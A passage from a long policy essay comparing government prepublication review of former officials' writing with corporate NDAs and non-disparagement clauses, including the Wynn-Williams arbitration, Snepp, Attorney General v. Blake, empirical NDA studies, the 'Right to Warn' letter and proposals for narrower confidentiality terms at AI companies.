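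The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. No result appears to be public, and *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the order was still in force on 4 December. In a *Guardian* essay a week earlier, Wynn-Williams described rehearsing sentences before saying them and worrying about being "crushed and bankrupted".

Meta has a better contractual case than OpenAI had. It paid a large sum for her silence, and she kept the money for over seven years before publishing, a delay that weakens her claim of duress. Meta said in 2018 that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, and its board told shareholders in 2022 that the company did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct. These statements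 give her some support on the harassment chapters but none on the chapters about China. They were also general announcements and did not release her from any obligation.

The unpaid expenses may be her best argument. If Meta withheld $310,953 that the agreement obliged it to pay, it breached the agreement first, and a serious enough breach by one side can free the other from its promises. Meta can answer that she still received most of what she was promised. She could also argue that the $50,000 is a penalty, because the agreement bans critical comments to "any person or entity", and she would owe the same amount for a remark to a neighbour as for a television interview.

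### One insider under both systems

Suppose a former insider owns $2 million in vested equity and can either write a book with ten critical passages for a $200,000 advance or publish a single critical article for no pay. The table shows how three sanctions would apply to each choice, assuming a court or arbitrator would enforce them in full.

| | Constructive trust | Forfeiture of vested equity | $50,000 per breach |
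|---|---|---|---|
| Book with a $200,000 advance | $200,000 | $2 million | $50,000 to $500,000, depending on whether the book counts as one breach or ten |
| Unpaid article | Nothing | $2 million | $50,000 |

A constructive trust can take only what the author earned from the speech, which the Supreme Court majority considered an advantage of the remedy. Expecting to lose the advance removes an author's financial reason to write the book, but it doesn't create a financial reason to keep quiet. Someone who mainly wants to be heard can publish an article for free, leaving the trust nothing to take.

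Insiders who speak in breach forfeit pay for work they finished years ago. The amount depends on how long they stayed and how well the company has done since, not on what they say or how many people read it. If the company's value doubles, an article that would have cost the insider $2 million costs $4 million. Early employees in senior jobs usually have the most equity, so the people who stand to lose the most are also likely to know a good deal.

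The threat does not have to be certain, either. If the insider thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would cancel the equity and win in court, the article's expected cost is $200,000, as much as the trust would take from the book. Most people would probably fear the threat more than that calculation suggests, because a 10% chance of losing nearly everything they own is worse than a bill they could pay out of the advance.

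Forfeiture becomes a somewhat weaker threat over time. Once the insider has sold the equity, the company can no longer cancel it and has to sue to recover the money. By contrast, the former official's duty to submit writings lasts for life, and the government can claim the earnings from each new book published in breach through a constructive trust.

#### What the example leaves out

The table understates how harsh the government's system is. Someone who reveals classified information in an unpaid article can go to prison, which is worse than losing any amount of equity. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, but criticising a company is not. The writer of the article could also lose a security clearance and the job that depends on it.

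Legal fees can exceed either sanction. Fighting a case like Wynn-Williams's for more than a year, before two arbitrators and a federal judge, could plausibly use up the whole $200,000 advance. Good Morning America reported that Bissonnette would also have to pay the government more than $1.3 million for its legal costs, though the other accounts of his settlement do not mention it. Authors also commonly promise in their publishing contracts to cover the publisher's losses if someone sues over the book.

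A constructive trust over the full $200,000 advance would leave the author worse off than if they had never started the book. A literary agent typically keeps 15% of the advance, or $30,000 here, and the author may have spent two years writing.

### George Blake's autobiography

Meta's claim to Wynn-Williams's book earnings raises the question whether a private employer can obtain what the government obtained from Snepp. The leading English case also involved a spy, but the judges decided it under contract law, which companies can also rely on.

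George Blake joined Britain's Secret Intelligence Service in 1944 and signed an undertaking not to disclose official information, in the press or in a book, during or after his service. From 1951 he spied for the Soviet Union. A court sentenced him to 42 years in prison in 1961, and five years later he escaped and went to Moscow. In 1989 the publisher Jonathan Cape agreed to pay him £150,000 for his autobiography, *No Other Choice*. Nothing in the book was still confidential when it appeared in 1990, but the government sought the roughly £90,000 that the publisher still owed him.

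English courts normally base damages for a broken contract on what the other side lost, and the government had lost nothing it could measure. The trial judge had also rejected its argument that Blake still owed it a fiduciary duty, the basis of the American ruling against Snepp. In *Attorney General v. Blake* (2000), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, nonetheless awarded the government, by four to one, a sum equal to whatever the publisher owed Blake.

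Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, held that a court may make someone hand over the profits from breaking a contract in exceptional cases, when the usual remedies are inadequate. He wrote that a useful guide was whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity and so in taking the profit. The breach being deliberate, or letting the person earn more elsewhere, was not enough. Blake's case qualified because an intelligence service depends on its members' secrecy, and none of them should have a financial reason to break it. His undertaking was also very close to a fiduciary duty. Lord Nicholls noted that the majority in the American case *Snepp* had reached a similar result.

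Lord Hobhouse dissented. He thought the government had suffered no loss and that his colleagues were really punishing a traitor. That fairly describes why the case felt easy, but it is less clear what the decision means for a defendant whom nobody wants to punish.

#### Whether a private employer could win the same remedy

An English court could apply *Blake* to a former technology employee and take the profits from speaking in breach, but this is unlikely, at least for criticism. A judge applied *Blake* to a commercial dispute in 2001, when the oil company Esso recovered profits from a petrol station operator that had broken a pricing agreement. Two years later, in a case about Jimi Hendrix recordings, the Court of Appeal refused to order a record company to hand over all its profits and awarded a reasonable fee instead. English judges have treated the full remedy as exceptional since.

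An AI company would have its best chance under *Blake* against a former researcher who sold a book full of its technical secrets. But it would hardly need *Blake* in that case, because the law on confidential information and trade secrets already lets an owner claim the profits of misuse. If the book only criticised the company, the company would have to explain why a remedy that the Lords created for an intelligence service should protect its reputation. Defamation law already protects the company against damaging falsehoods, and the company has a much weaker claim to the profits of true statements.

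American law is somewhat more open to claims for profits. The *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, would allow such a claim when someone breaks a contract deliberately and damages would not adequately protect the other side. Meta could argue that Wynn-Williams knew about her promise and that nobody can measure harm to a reputation. But Meta also demands $50,000 per breach, and if the parties agreed on that sum, it will have trouble showing that damages are inadequate.

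### What the public learns from a court and from an arbitrator

The government's complaint against Bissonnette, the settlement he signed, and the rulings against Snepp and Snowden are all public. Later authors therefore know roughly what they would owe, and critics can attack the courts' reasoning, as law professors have done with *Snepp* for decades.

The public learned from these court cases what the writers had to pay, but little about the books themselves, and rarely whether publishing them had done any harm. The judges in Snepp's case never examined whether his book contained secrets, Bissonnette settled before a trial, and the evidence that troubled the judge in Bolton's civil case was classified.

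Arbitration hearings are private, and arbitrators' decisions do not bind anyone in later cases. Courts can set an award aside for reasons such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the law. A person who loses therefore has little chance of getting a court to reconsider the case.

Much of what is known about the Wynn-Williams case is public because Meta wanted it to be. The company posted the emergency ruling on its own website and called the book "false and defamatory". The emergency ruling had not found that. The publisher pointed out in Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* that the ruling made no reference to the claims in the book. If Meta had sued for defamation instead, it would have had to prove in open court that particular statements were false. In the arbitration, it only has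 to show that they were critical, even if they were true.

Wynn-Williams made most of the rest public by going to court, where she could quote the severance agreement and describe what the arbitrators had said. Her account is one-sided, and outsiders cannot check it without the transcripts or Meta's full submissions. If the arbitrator has reached a decision since October, neither side appears to have released it. An employee at another company with a similar clause therefore cannot find out whether an arbitrator would enforce the sum of $50,000 per breach.

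## How much lawful speech each system prevents

Most people who sign these agreements never face a lawsuit or an arbitrator, because they keep quiet. Some are keeping real secrets, but others hold back things they are entitled to say, such as an unclassified anecdote or a complaint that no court would punish. Nobody can count the articles people decided not to write, so estimates of how much speech is lost have to rely on authors' own accounts, agency records, and changes in what employees say after the law changes.

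### Five authors' accounts of government review

The most detailed accounts come from the five former officials who challenged prepublication review in 2019. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Edgar, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) describes what each alleges happened. The courts dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so the government never had to answer the allegations one by one.

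Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked at ODNI for two years, submitted a short history of the CIA in January 2013. Almost six months later, ODNI told him to make extensive cuts that the CIA wanted. He says he had cited public sources for everything the CIA cut, and that government agencies had published some of it. He appealed, then met two CIA reviewers, and recovered about 80% of the deleted material. The process took ten months.

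This figure is more persuasive than most of the complaint because the agencies themselves later allowed the text. An author who gave up sooner would have lost material that the government was willing to see published. But some of the text was reworded before it was allowed, so the reviewers may have had good reason to object to the original sentences. The existence of public sources doesn't settle whether the reviewers were right either, since a former official can confirm a leak by repeating it.

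Two of the others were less willing or less able to wait than Immerman. Timothy Edgar, a lawyer, waited three months for a decision on his book about surveillance. He disagreed with some of the cuts but didn't challenge them, because he had already moved publication from spring to autumn and wanted to stay on good terms with the people who would review his next manuscript. Mark Fallon, a former Navy counterterrorism investigator, wanted his book on the torture of prisoners to appear early in the Trump administration, when the president was talking about bringing torture back. The Defense Department took nearly eight months and demanded 113 cuts, including some news articles he had cited. Fallon accepted them all, and the book came out in October 2017, seven months late.

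There is no reliable estimate of how many of the 113 cuts to Fallon's book were unnecessary, because Fallon didn't appeal. If reviewers were wrong as often as they seem to have been about Immerman's book, the number would be about 90, but one historian's experience is far too little to support that estimate.

Melvin Goodman, a CIA analyst for 24 years, has published nine books. The CIA usually reviewed them in less than two months, but it took eleven months to review *Whistleblower at the CIA*, and his publisher threatened to cancel the contract. Goodman believes that every change the CIA demanded was meant to spare it embarrassment. The longer review fits that suspicion, but the CIA also had a large backlog by 2017, which would be a simpler explanation.

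Some of the lost speech was never written, so there is no deleted passage to examine. Goodman kept public information about Gina Haspel, then the CIA's director, out of a later manuscript to avoid a dispute. Immerman dropped articles he had already researched. Fallon turned down offers to write about breaking news because an editor who needs an article the next day cannot wait for a reviewer.

The only evidence for these decisions is the testimony of the five plaintiffs, who had an interest in winning their lawsuit. Niemeyer let them sue because he found the alleged effect "objectively reasonable", meaning that the rules would probably deter a person of ordinary firmness, but he made no finding that the allegations were true.

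Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer, did not learn that she was supposed to submit her writing for review until the eve of publishing a memoir about misogyny and sexual violence in the military. She published it without review in March 2019 and said she would not submit future work, though she worried that the Defense Department might punish her. A rule deters only people who know about it, which is one reason the number of people under a lifetime duty is a poor measure of how many it silences.

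The ACLU and the Knight Institute had every reason to choose plaintiffs with bad experiences, and five people are too few to show what usually happens to the rest. But the lawsuit also leaves out people whom review deters from writing. Its plaintiffs include unusually determined authors, such as Immerman, who has written twelve books, and Goodman, who has written nine. A retired analyst who reads the rules and abandons a first article will never appear in a lawsuit. Neither will people who refuse the job to protect their freedom to write, as one of the writers at Just Security did when turning down national security positions.

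### What agency records add

The two groups also sued for government records, and agencies released thousands of pages before the cases ended, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *ACLU v. CIA & Knight Institute v. DOD*. The most useful document is a draft report by the CIA's inspector general. A brief by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2021) lists a 2017 inspector general's report on the subject.

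The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, of which about 3,400 were manuscripts. Its reviewers read roughly 1,000 pages a year in the mid-1970s and 150,000 in 2014. In 1983 the head of its review board told Congress that the average review took 13 days. The inspector general's draft projected that a book would take more than a year.

These figures show a system under strain, but they don't measure lost speech, because they cover only people who wrote something and submitted it for review. The 13-day average seems to have covered submissions of every length, while the one-year figure was a projection for books only. The Intercept's *Widespread Censorship of Former Government Employees Violates the First Amendment, Lawsuit Says* presents that projection as the average time for a book, which goes further than the sentence quoted in the complaint.

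The Intercept also reports that Hillary Clinton's memoir cleared review in seven weeks and James Comey's in eight, and that emails show senior officials pressing reviewers to hurry. Clinton had run the State Department and Comey the FBI, so their review times are not quite comparable with the CIA's backlog, and the emails are better evidence of favouritism. The CIA has also exempted some authors from its normal process because they had a record of compliance. ACLU of D.C.'s *ACLU v. CIA (pre-publication review FOIA)* says the group wanted their names to see whether the agency had favoured friendly writers. In November 2021 a court let the CIA withhold them.

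Favouritism cannot explain all the odd cuts. Thomas Willemain, a former NSA employee, wrote a memoir partly to counter the agency's bad image, but he says its reviewers still removed a fact that the NSA had declassified in a court filing. The Army cleared Anthony Shaffer's war memoir with modest changes, but the Defense Intelligence Agency and others then objected to about 250 passages, including one explaining that "sig int" means signals intelligence. Reviewers could easily make cuts like these without any political motive if they get into trouble for missing a secret but never for deleting a harmless sentence.

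A refusal rate would be more informative than waiting times, but Edgar and colleagues do not give one. Even a low rate would not necessarily mean that review prevents little speech, because authors who expect trouble remove doubtful passages before they submit.

The government may already have better numbers, because Directive 711 requires review records that include a summary of each final answer. If ODNI published how much text authors recover on appeal, readers could see whether Immerman's 80% was typical. Even complete records would omit people who never submitted anything.

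### What employees wrote after three states limited NDAs

Economists can measure some of the speech that NDAs prevent in private companies because three states restricted the agreements at known dates. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. If NDAs had been keeping people quiet, employees in those states should have become more critical of their employers after the laws changed.

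Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, tested whether NDAs suppress complaints, using about 3.65 million employer reviews posted on Glassdoor between January 2015 and June 2021. They couldn't simply compare workplaces with and without NDAs, because industries that use more NDAs get better ratings, which might mean that NDAs suppress complaints or only that those industries treat people well.

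They also couldn't rely on a before-and-after comparison alone, since the same states had passed other measures against harassment that might have improved workplaces. They therefore combined three comparisons: before and after each law, between states with and without one, and between industries where NDAs are common and industries where they are rarer. In professional, scientific and technical services, 70% of workers had an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. A law about NDAs should have had more effect there than in construction, whereas a general change in a state's workplaces should have affected both.

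The laws would lower ratings by an estimated 0.27 of a star in an industry where everyone had an NDA. About 60% of workers had one on average, so the typical effect was 0.16 of a star (0.27 × 0.6), or nearly 5% of the average rating of 3.5. In the final version of the study, published in 2026, the fall is about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works.

Reviewers also wrote about 8% more on a job's drawbacks, while the section on its good points stayed the same length. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, but in the earlier version fewer than 2% of reviews mentioned it to begin with, so the increase amounts to four or five more in every thousand. People who left poor ratings also became roughly a fifth less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation.

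*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), finds that safety and other workplace conditions improved after states limited NDAs. This makes it more likely that reviews got worse because employees were reporting problems they had previously kept to themselves, rather than because workplaces had deteriorated.

The laws may not be the only cause of these effects. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the main effects to news coverage of NDAs, and found a similar but temporary drop in ratings after the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Hearing that other people were speaking apparently mattered as much to some employees as gaining a new legal right.

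#### From anonymous reviews to public warnings

Anonymous reviews of bad managers are weak evidence of how NDAs affect signed essays about dangerous products. Reviewers take a smaller risk because Glassdoor hides their names and has defeated most of the more than 100 lawsuits by employers seeking them. A well-known AI researcher who publishes a warning lacks that protection. An NDA could affect that researcher much more than it affects Glassdoor ratings, but the study cannot show how much more.

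The laws also lifted restrictions only on speech about certain unlawful conduct, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of criticism at issue in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind disputes.

News reports come closer to public warnings. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compares press coverage of companies based in the same three states with coverage of those elsewhere, from 2018 to 2021. After the laws changed, companies in the three states attracted more articles, and more negative ones, on subjects such as legal trouble and crime. Journalists also cited employees or anonymous sources more often. Share prices reacted more strongly to the negative articles, so investors seem to have learned something new from them.

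The increase came from companies with large workforces and companies that the press already followed closely. An employee can stay anonymous more easily among thousands of colleagues than on a twelve-person safety team. A company's headquarters are only a rough guide to which state's law protects its employees, since a company based in California may have most of its staff in Texas. Holstead and colleagues could observe only the conversations that journalists mentioned in print.

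### Clauses that work without a court

Many employees don't know when a contract term is void, so they don't know they can ignore it. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr 2024) found that employees tend to believe covenants not to compete are binding, including their own, even when the covenants are clearly unenforceable. This belief probably causes some of them to pass up better jobs.

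*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used survey data on 11,500 people and found that those with noncompete covenants changed jobs less often, even in states that do not enforce them. This is a correlation, and employers may impose covenants on staff who were likely to stay anyway.

Both studies are about changing jobs. A promise of silence would probably deter people more, because a critic usually earns nothing by taking the risk, unlike someone who joins a competitor. This is consistent with the fear that Google DeepMind staff described over a clause the company now promises not to enforce against people who leave.

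The wording of many NDAs encourages the mistake. Holstead and colleagues cite research by Hrdy and Seaman on employment contracts that surfaced in trade secret lawsuits. Of the contracts studied, 97% covered whatever the employer considered confidential, and 40% made no exception for information that was already public. An employee who took a contract without that exception literally would think they could not repeat a newspaper story. Contracts that end up in court may be stricter than most.

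Occasionally there is evidence of the speech an NDA suppresses, as in a case Sockin and colleagues describe. Pariss Athena spoke on a podcast about the racism she had experienced at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down because she had forgotten that she was under an NDA. If she had remembered earlier, there would have been no episode, and nobody would have known that the NDA had kept her quiet. Sockin and colleagues also quote an employment lawyer's advice to companies that a "strong letter" may be enough to get a bad review removed.

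A promise that suppressed nothing is just as hard to recognise. Counting everyone who signed as silenced would include Jacob Hilton, who signed OpenAI's terms only to keep his equity and may have had nothing he wanted to say for the first year.

Former officials can be equally unsure of their obligations. According to a CIA document that the ACLU and the Knight Institute obtained, the agency would not give authors a copy of the secrecy agreement they had signed, even though such agreements "are typically not classified". An author who signed decades ago and cannot reread the agreement will sensibly assume that its terms are as strict as they could be.

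### The leaks that secrecy prevents

All this lost speech might be justified if the agreements prevent enough harm, but there is little public evidence that they do. The CIA's page on its *Publications Review Board* says review helps avoid damage to national security but gives no figures. The CIA director's testimony about harm in Frank Snepp's case went largely untested.

The government cannot easily prove that review stopped a damaging disclosure, because it would have to reveal what the author nearly disclosed. It would also have to show that the author would have published the passage without review, and many authors submit their work because they want someone to catch their mistakes. About a fifth of the material first cut from Immerman's book stayed out. Outsiders cannot tell whether that fifth contained the secrets that review exists to protect or whether he simply ran out of energy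 to argue.

Slow review can also cause leaks. Just Security reports that some authors give up on review and publish without it, so nobody checks their work for secrets. Goodman sometimes did this with short, urgent articles that he was confident contained nothing classified, and the CIA sent him at least six letters reminding him of his duty. According to the inspector general's draft, the review board was struggling with timeliness and "to some extent thoroughness/quality". Rushed reviewers may miss real secrets as well as delete harmless facts.

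The research on companies has a similar gap. Holstead and colleagues found no change in financial news after states limited NDAs, which is mildly reassuring, but the study cannot show what would happen if companies had no NDAs at all. The laws left trade secrets protected, and a stolen manufacturing process is more likely to reach a competitor than a newspaper.

Limiting NDAs had at least one drawback unrelated to leaks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) finds that startups hired fewer women after states weakened NDAs, apparently because the companies saw a greater legal risk, although more women moved into leadership.

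Better averages would not settle whether secrecy justifies the lost speech, because the harms differ so much in size. Lost speech consists mostly of many small losses, such as a delayed book or an unwritten article. The case for secrecy rests on rare disasters. An exposed source could be killed, and a leaked training method could be worth more than every book advance in this history. Preventing one such leak in ten years might justify a good deal of inconvenience.

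But that argument supports only restrictions that could plausibly stop a leak. It can justify reviewing an analyst's chapter on a recent operation, and perhaps making the analyst wait for an answer. It is a much weaker justification for an eleven-month delay, and it doesn't justify a ban on criticism that reveals no secret.

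## Drafting terms that protect secrets and leave criticism free

A company can forbid a former researcher to publish its training methods and still leave the researcher free to call its managers reckless. Many agreements restrict far more than they need to, because broad wording has no immediate downside for the drafter and a gap might later expose one of the employer's secrets. Anyone who wants a narrower agreement has to decide what it covers, how long it lasts, who settles doubtful cases and what happens to people who break it.

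### Which information to cover

An agreement can define protected information by its subject, by where the employee learned it, or by the harm its disclosure would do. Government rules have mostly defined it by subject, which is why ODNI asked for every manuscript that discussed national security.

The Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*, from March 2022, proposes that former officials submit only manuscripts reasonably likely to contain or derive from classified information from their government service. Reviewers could remove only properly classified information that the author learned in that service.

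Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, in Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 5* (2020), also want reviewers to look only for classified information. The Defense Department had once cleared their newspaper article criticising prepublication review on condition that they add a disclaimer saying the views were not the government's, even though the disclaimer protected no secret.

The agencies' main reply is that authors cannot reliably tell which facts are dangerous, as the Department of Justice argued to the Supreme Court in 2022. The CIA warns of a "mosaic effect", in which details that are harmless alone do damage when combined. Goldsmith and Hathaway partly agree, and in Just Security's *A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review* (2025) they doubt that ODNI could have given authors much more concrete guidance.

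An AI company can make the same argument. Suppose a former researcher writes an essay meant only to complain about long hours, and mentions that a model took eleven weeks to train. If the company has already announced that it used 50,000 chips, a competitor can multiply the two and estimate that training took about 92 million chip-hours, a figure the company may have tried hard to hide.

That risk justifies protecting training times and similar figures, which a drafter can name, but not everything the company has left unpublished. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. He imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. A broad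 NDA would stop an employee from repeating this outside the company, even though competitors would learn nothing from the remark about how the technology works.

Companies can reasonably object to former employees publishing internal discussions. People who expect to read their own words in a newspaper say less in meetings and write less down, and a safety team needs members who will admit in writing that a test went badly. A drafter can protect that candour by barring former employees, for a year or two, from quoting private messages or naming the colleagues who wrote them, while leaving them free to say what the company decided. The public has an interest in knowing that a company released a model after a failed test, but seldom needs the name of the engineer who first suggested releasing it.

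### Whether to restrict criticism

A non-disparagement clause is easiest to defend when it is freely negotiated. For example, a departing manager, advised by an independent lawyer, might accept a year's salary in return for not disparaging the company, while the company promises not to disparage the manager. Both avoid a public quarrel, and the manager can look for work without the company's complaints getting in the way. If the law banned such agreements, some people would lose an option they wanted, and companies would probably offer less severance.

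This argument is good when the dispute is about the manager's performance, but much weaker when the manager knows of a danger to the public, because the people who would have heard the warning never agreed to the bargain and get none of the money. The price is also hard to judge, as Neel Nanda found after leaving Anthropic, even though he had a lawyer.

A drafter who keeps the clause should therefore offer it only for extra pay, let it expire after a year or two, and exempt warnings about public danger and suspected lawbreaking. A narrower mutual promise would often be enough. Each side could promise not to make statements it knows to be false, and the company could agree on the wording of a reference, which would protect the manager's job search without silencing anyone.

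### How long the duty should last

The Knight Institute would require review only from people who have held a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, and only for ten years after they leave government. The analyst who left at 35 could stop submitting work at 45. Former officials would still have to keep secrets for life and could be prosecuted for revealing them.

The Institute points out that review has never done much to stop deliberate leaks, because people who intend to leak do not submit their manuscripts. Review catches accidental disclosures, and someone who left a decade ago, or never saw the most sensitive material, is unlikely to do serious harm by accident. Requiring fewer authors to submit would also give reviewers more time for the manuscripts that matter.

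Goldsmith and Hathaway support the ten-year limit but would count it from when the clearance was last active. Someone who left the CIA in 2010 and kept a clearance as a contractor until 2025 could stop submitting work for review in 2020 under the Institute's wording, but not until 2035 under theirs. Their version makes more sense, since the contractor was still learning secrets in 2024.

The time limit on review is hardest to defend for secrets that stay dangerous for decades, such as the identity of a foreign source. An author who left twenty years ago may also have forgotten whether a detail came from a file or a newspaper. In Just Security's *The ODNI's New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*, Goldsmith and Hathaway suggest exceptions for a few extremely sensitive programmes. As an alternative to ending review, they propose making it optional after ten years and guaranteeing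 that nobody could punish an author for publishing text the government had cleared.

With both additions, a ten-year limit would be better than a lifetime duty. But agencies would have to tell departing officials which of their programmes the exceptions covered. Otherwise, agencies could later claim that the exceptions covered almost anything.

A company's confidentiality agreement should protect a trade secret for as long as it remains secret, because letting the duty lapse may weaken the company's legal claim to it. Most other confidential information, such as a launch date or a budget, loses its value within two or three years, so the duty to protect it can end then.

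### What happens when a reviewer misses a deadline

The Institute would give agencies three days to review anything shorter than 1,500 words, 14 days for up to 10,000 words, and 30 days for longer works. Directive 711 sets slower targets, which agencies can miss without penalty.

Under the Institute's proposal, an agency that missed a deadline could no longer punish the author for publishing without permission, whether by claiming the proceeds or by revoking a clearance. In 2020, Goldsmith and Hathaway proposed a simpler rule, that an author who gets no response within thirty days should be free to publish. Just Security has described such proposals as "de facto approval", but the Institute's version would only remove the penalties for publishing without permission, and an author who revealed a real secret could still face prosecution.

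That seems the right limit. If the rule had covered the National Security Council, officials could not have threatened John Bolton's royalties merely by withholding a letter. But a clerk's oversight still would not have made it lawful to publish a source's name.

The Institute would also let authors ask a court to order a late agency to finish its review within seven days and pay their legal fees. If an author disputed a cut, the agency would have to bring the case to court, perhaps within five days. The judge would then weigh the public's interest in reading the passage against the need for secrecy.

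Agencies have practical reasons for resisting fixed deadlines. The Justice Department called it common sense that reviewing a book might take longer than the 25 or 30 days that agencies aim for. The Institute's schedule would allow the same 30 days for a 100,000-word book as for a 12,000-word essay. Rebecca H. (2016), in *The "Right to Write" in the Information Age*, an article in the CIA's journal, notes that review staff may not work full time. A special committee needed about a year to review the memoir of George Tenet, a former CIA director. The agency also lacked a searchable archive of cleared material, and it sometimes blacked out passages it had already approved when authors reused them. Rebecca H. nevertheless called Goldsmith and Hathaway's demand for change "not unreasonable".

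A more serious objection concerns allies. If a foreign intelligence service's secret is published because an American office missed a deadline, the service will not be reassured that the author is still liable. The congressional intelligence committees were also worried in 2017 that people had published classified information after skipping review. Goldsmith and Hathaway reply that many people skip review because it is so slow. They and the committees can both be right, and a shorter, narrower review would be easier to obey and leave people less excuse for skipping it.

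Goldsmith and Hathaway also argue in *The Scope of the Prepublication Review Problem*, published by Just Security, that the government should accept a small risk of disclosure, because a system that tolerates none places nearly the whole burden on free speech. They add that review protects less than it appears to, because hackers may get a draft from the author's computer or email before a reviewer sees it.

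The short deadlines for articles are reasonable. Thirty days is probably too short for a book unless Congress also pays for more reviewers, as the Institute proposes.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies put their own proposals to the industry. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal activity, while nobody yet regulates many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to:

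- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

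Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports that many of the committee's members sat on the company's board. The committee was therefore not the independent organisation the signatories wanted.

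OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to drop their non-disparagement terms, so little in the first request was new to them. Google DeepMind, where two of the signatories worked or had worked, included its lifetime ban in an agreement that Andreas Kirsch signed the same year.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who dislikes the answer to a complaint could declare that the process had failed. Neither OpenAI's promises of 2024 nor Anthropic's current policy grants it. In Saunders's example, a company promises to respond within 30 days, and an employee who hears nothing by then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. A deadline works when the company is silent, but not when it sends a reply that the employee finds inadequate. Someone else has to judge that reply, and the independent organisation is the obvious choice.

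The letter would let employees go straight to the public until their company created such a process, so a company could end that freedom at any time by building a fair one. The signatories also accepted limits. Saunders's example of bad conduct is an employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

### Signing, showing and breaking the agreement

A company should send every document, including the exit papers, with the job offer, so that the candidate can compare employers and can still refuse. The Knight Institute wants government agencies to publish all their review contracts and policies on one website. One CIA regulation became public in its current form only after the Institute and the ACLU sued for it.

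Companies have one good reason to keep an agreement confidential. If the size of a severance payment becomes known, the next person to leave will ask for as much. That justifies hiding the amount, but not the clause that forbids criticism. According to The Decoder, Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warned that technology companies can divide, and so weaken, the people who might hold them to account. A secret clause divides people because nobody who signs it can find out who else did.

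The penalty for a breach should depend on the harm. Forfeiture of vested equity is the same however much harm the breach causes, so an agreement should rule it out, along with exclusion from share sales. Damages alone may not deter a former employee, who could never pay for the loss of a valuable training method, but the company can also ask a court to stop the disclosure, and stealing a trade secret is a crime.

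### Whether an AI company should offer to review essays

A researcher with a finished essay may not know whether a sentence in it breaches an NDA. The CIA describes its review partly as a "safe harbor" from legal liability, but the researcher has nothing like it. An AI company could provide one by offering to read drafts, mark the confidential passages and promise not to sue over the rest. Written clearance would also reassure a nervous publisher.

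The company knows best which details a competitor could use, so its reviewers would probably catch the eleven weeks of training. But they would also have a commercial reason to call an embarrassing fact confidential, and a reviewer might report to the executive whom the essay criticises. Government reviewers face a similar temptation. A former senior intelligence official told Goldsmith and Hathaway that if the CIA disliked a manuscript, there was a good chance the agency would find an excuse to delay or cut it. Standards also change with the leadership. According to Rebecca H., the CIA's board allowed very little under Porter Goss and far more under several other directors.

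In-house review would also warn the company that criticism was coming. Meta needed five days to get its order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, so a critic who submitted a draft a month early would give an employer plenty of time to get one too. The draft might not stay with the reviewers, either. Either Goldsmith or Hathaway once discovered that a manuscript submitted to the government had circulated far beyond the people reviewing it.

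A neutral reviewer would avoid most of this. The company and its staff could jointly choose a lawyer with technical advisers, who would keep the draft and the author's name from the company. But an outsider, like the author, may not realise that a training time is sensitive, so the company would need to give the reviewer an up-to-date list of protected subjects. The reviewer could then send the company only the sentences that touched on those subjects, though a distinctive sentence might still reveal who wrote it.

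The company would also worry about being bound by an outside reviewer's decision if the reviewer mistakenly cleared disclosure of a method worth billions. It could have five days to challenge a clearance in court, much as the Knight Institute proposes for agencies, and lose the right to object after that. A reviewer who depends on the company for future paid work may also favor it. A single fixed term that the company cannot renew would help.

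As a penalty for missing a review deadline, the government can give up its power to punish authors who skip review. A company running a voluntary scheme has no such power to give up, because researchers have no duty to submit anything. If its reviewer is late, the company could instead give up any claim for money over the submitted passages, while keeping the right to ask a court to stop the publication of a trade secret.

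An AI company should offer review on these terms. Its own staff are suited only to answering quick factual questions, such as whether the company has already published a particular number. An author can ask these questions without showing anyone the essay.

### A lifetime ban rewritten

Suppose the researcher's exit papers contain this clause:

> You will never say anything negative about the Company, its leaders or its products, during or after your employment. You will keep this agreement secret. If you break these promises, the Company may cancel your vested equity.

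A narrow confidentiality clause could replace it, beginning with what the company needs to protect.

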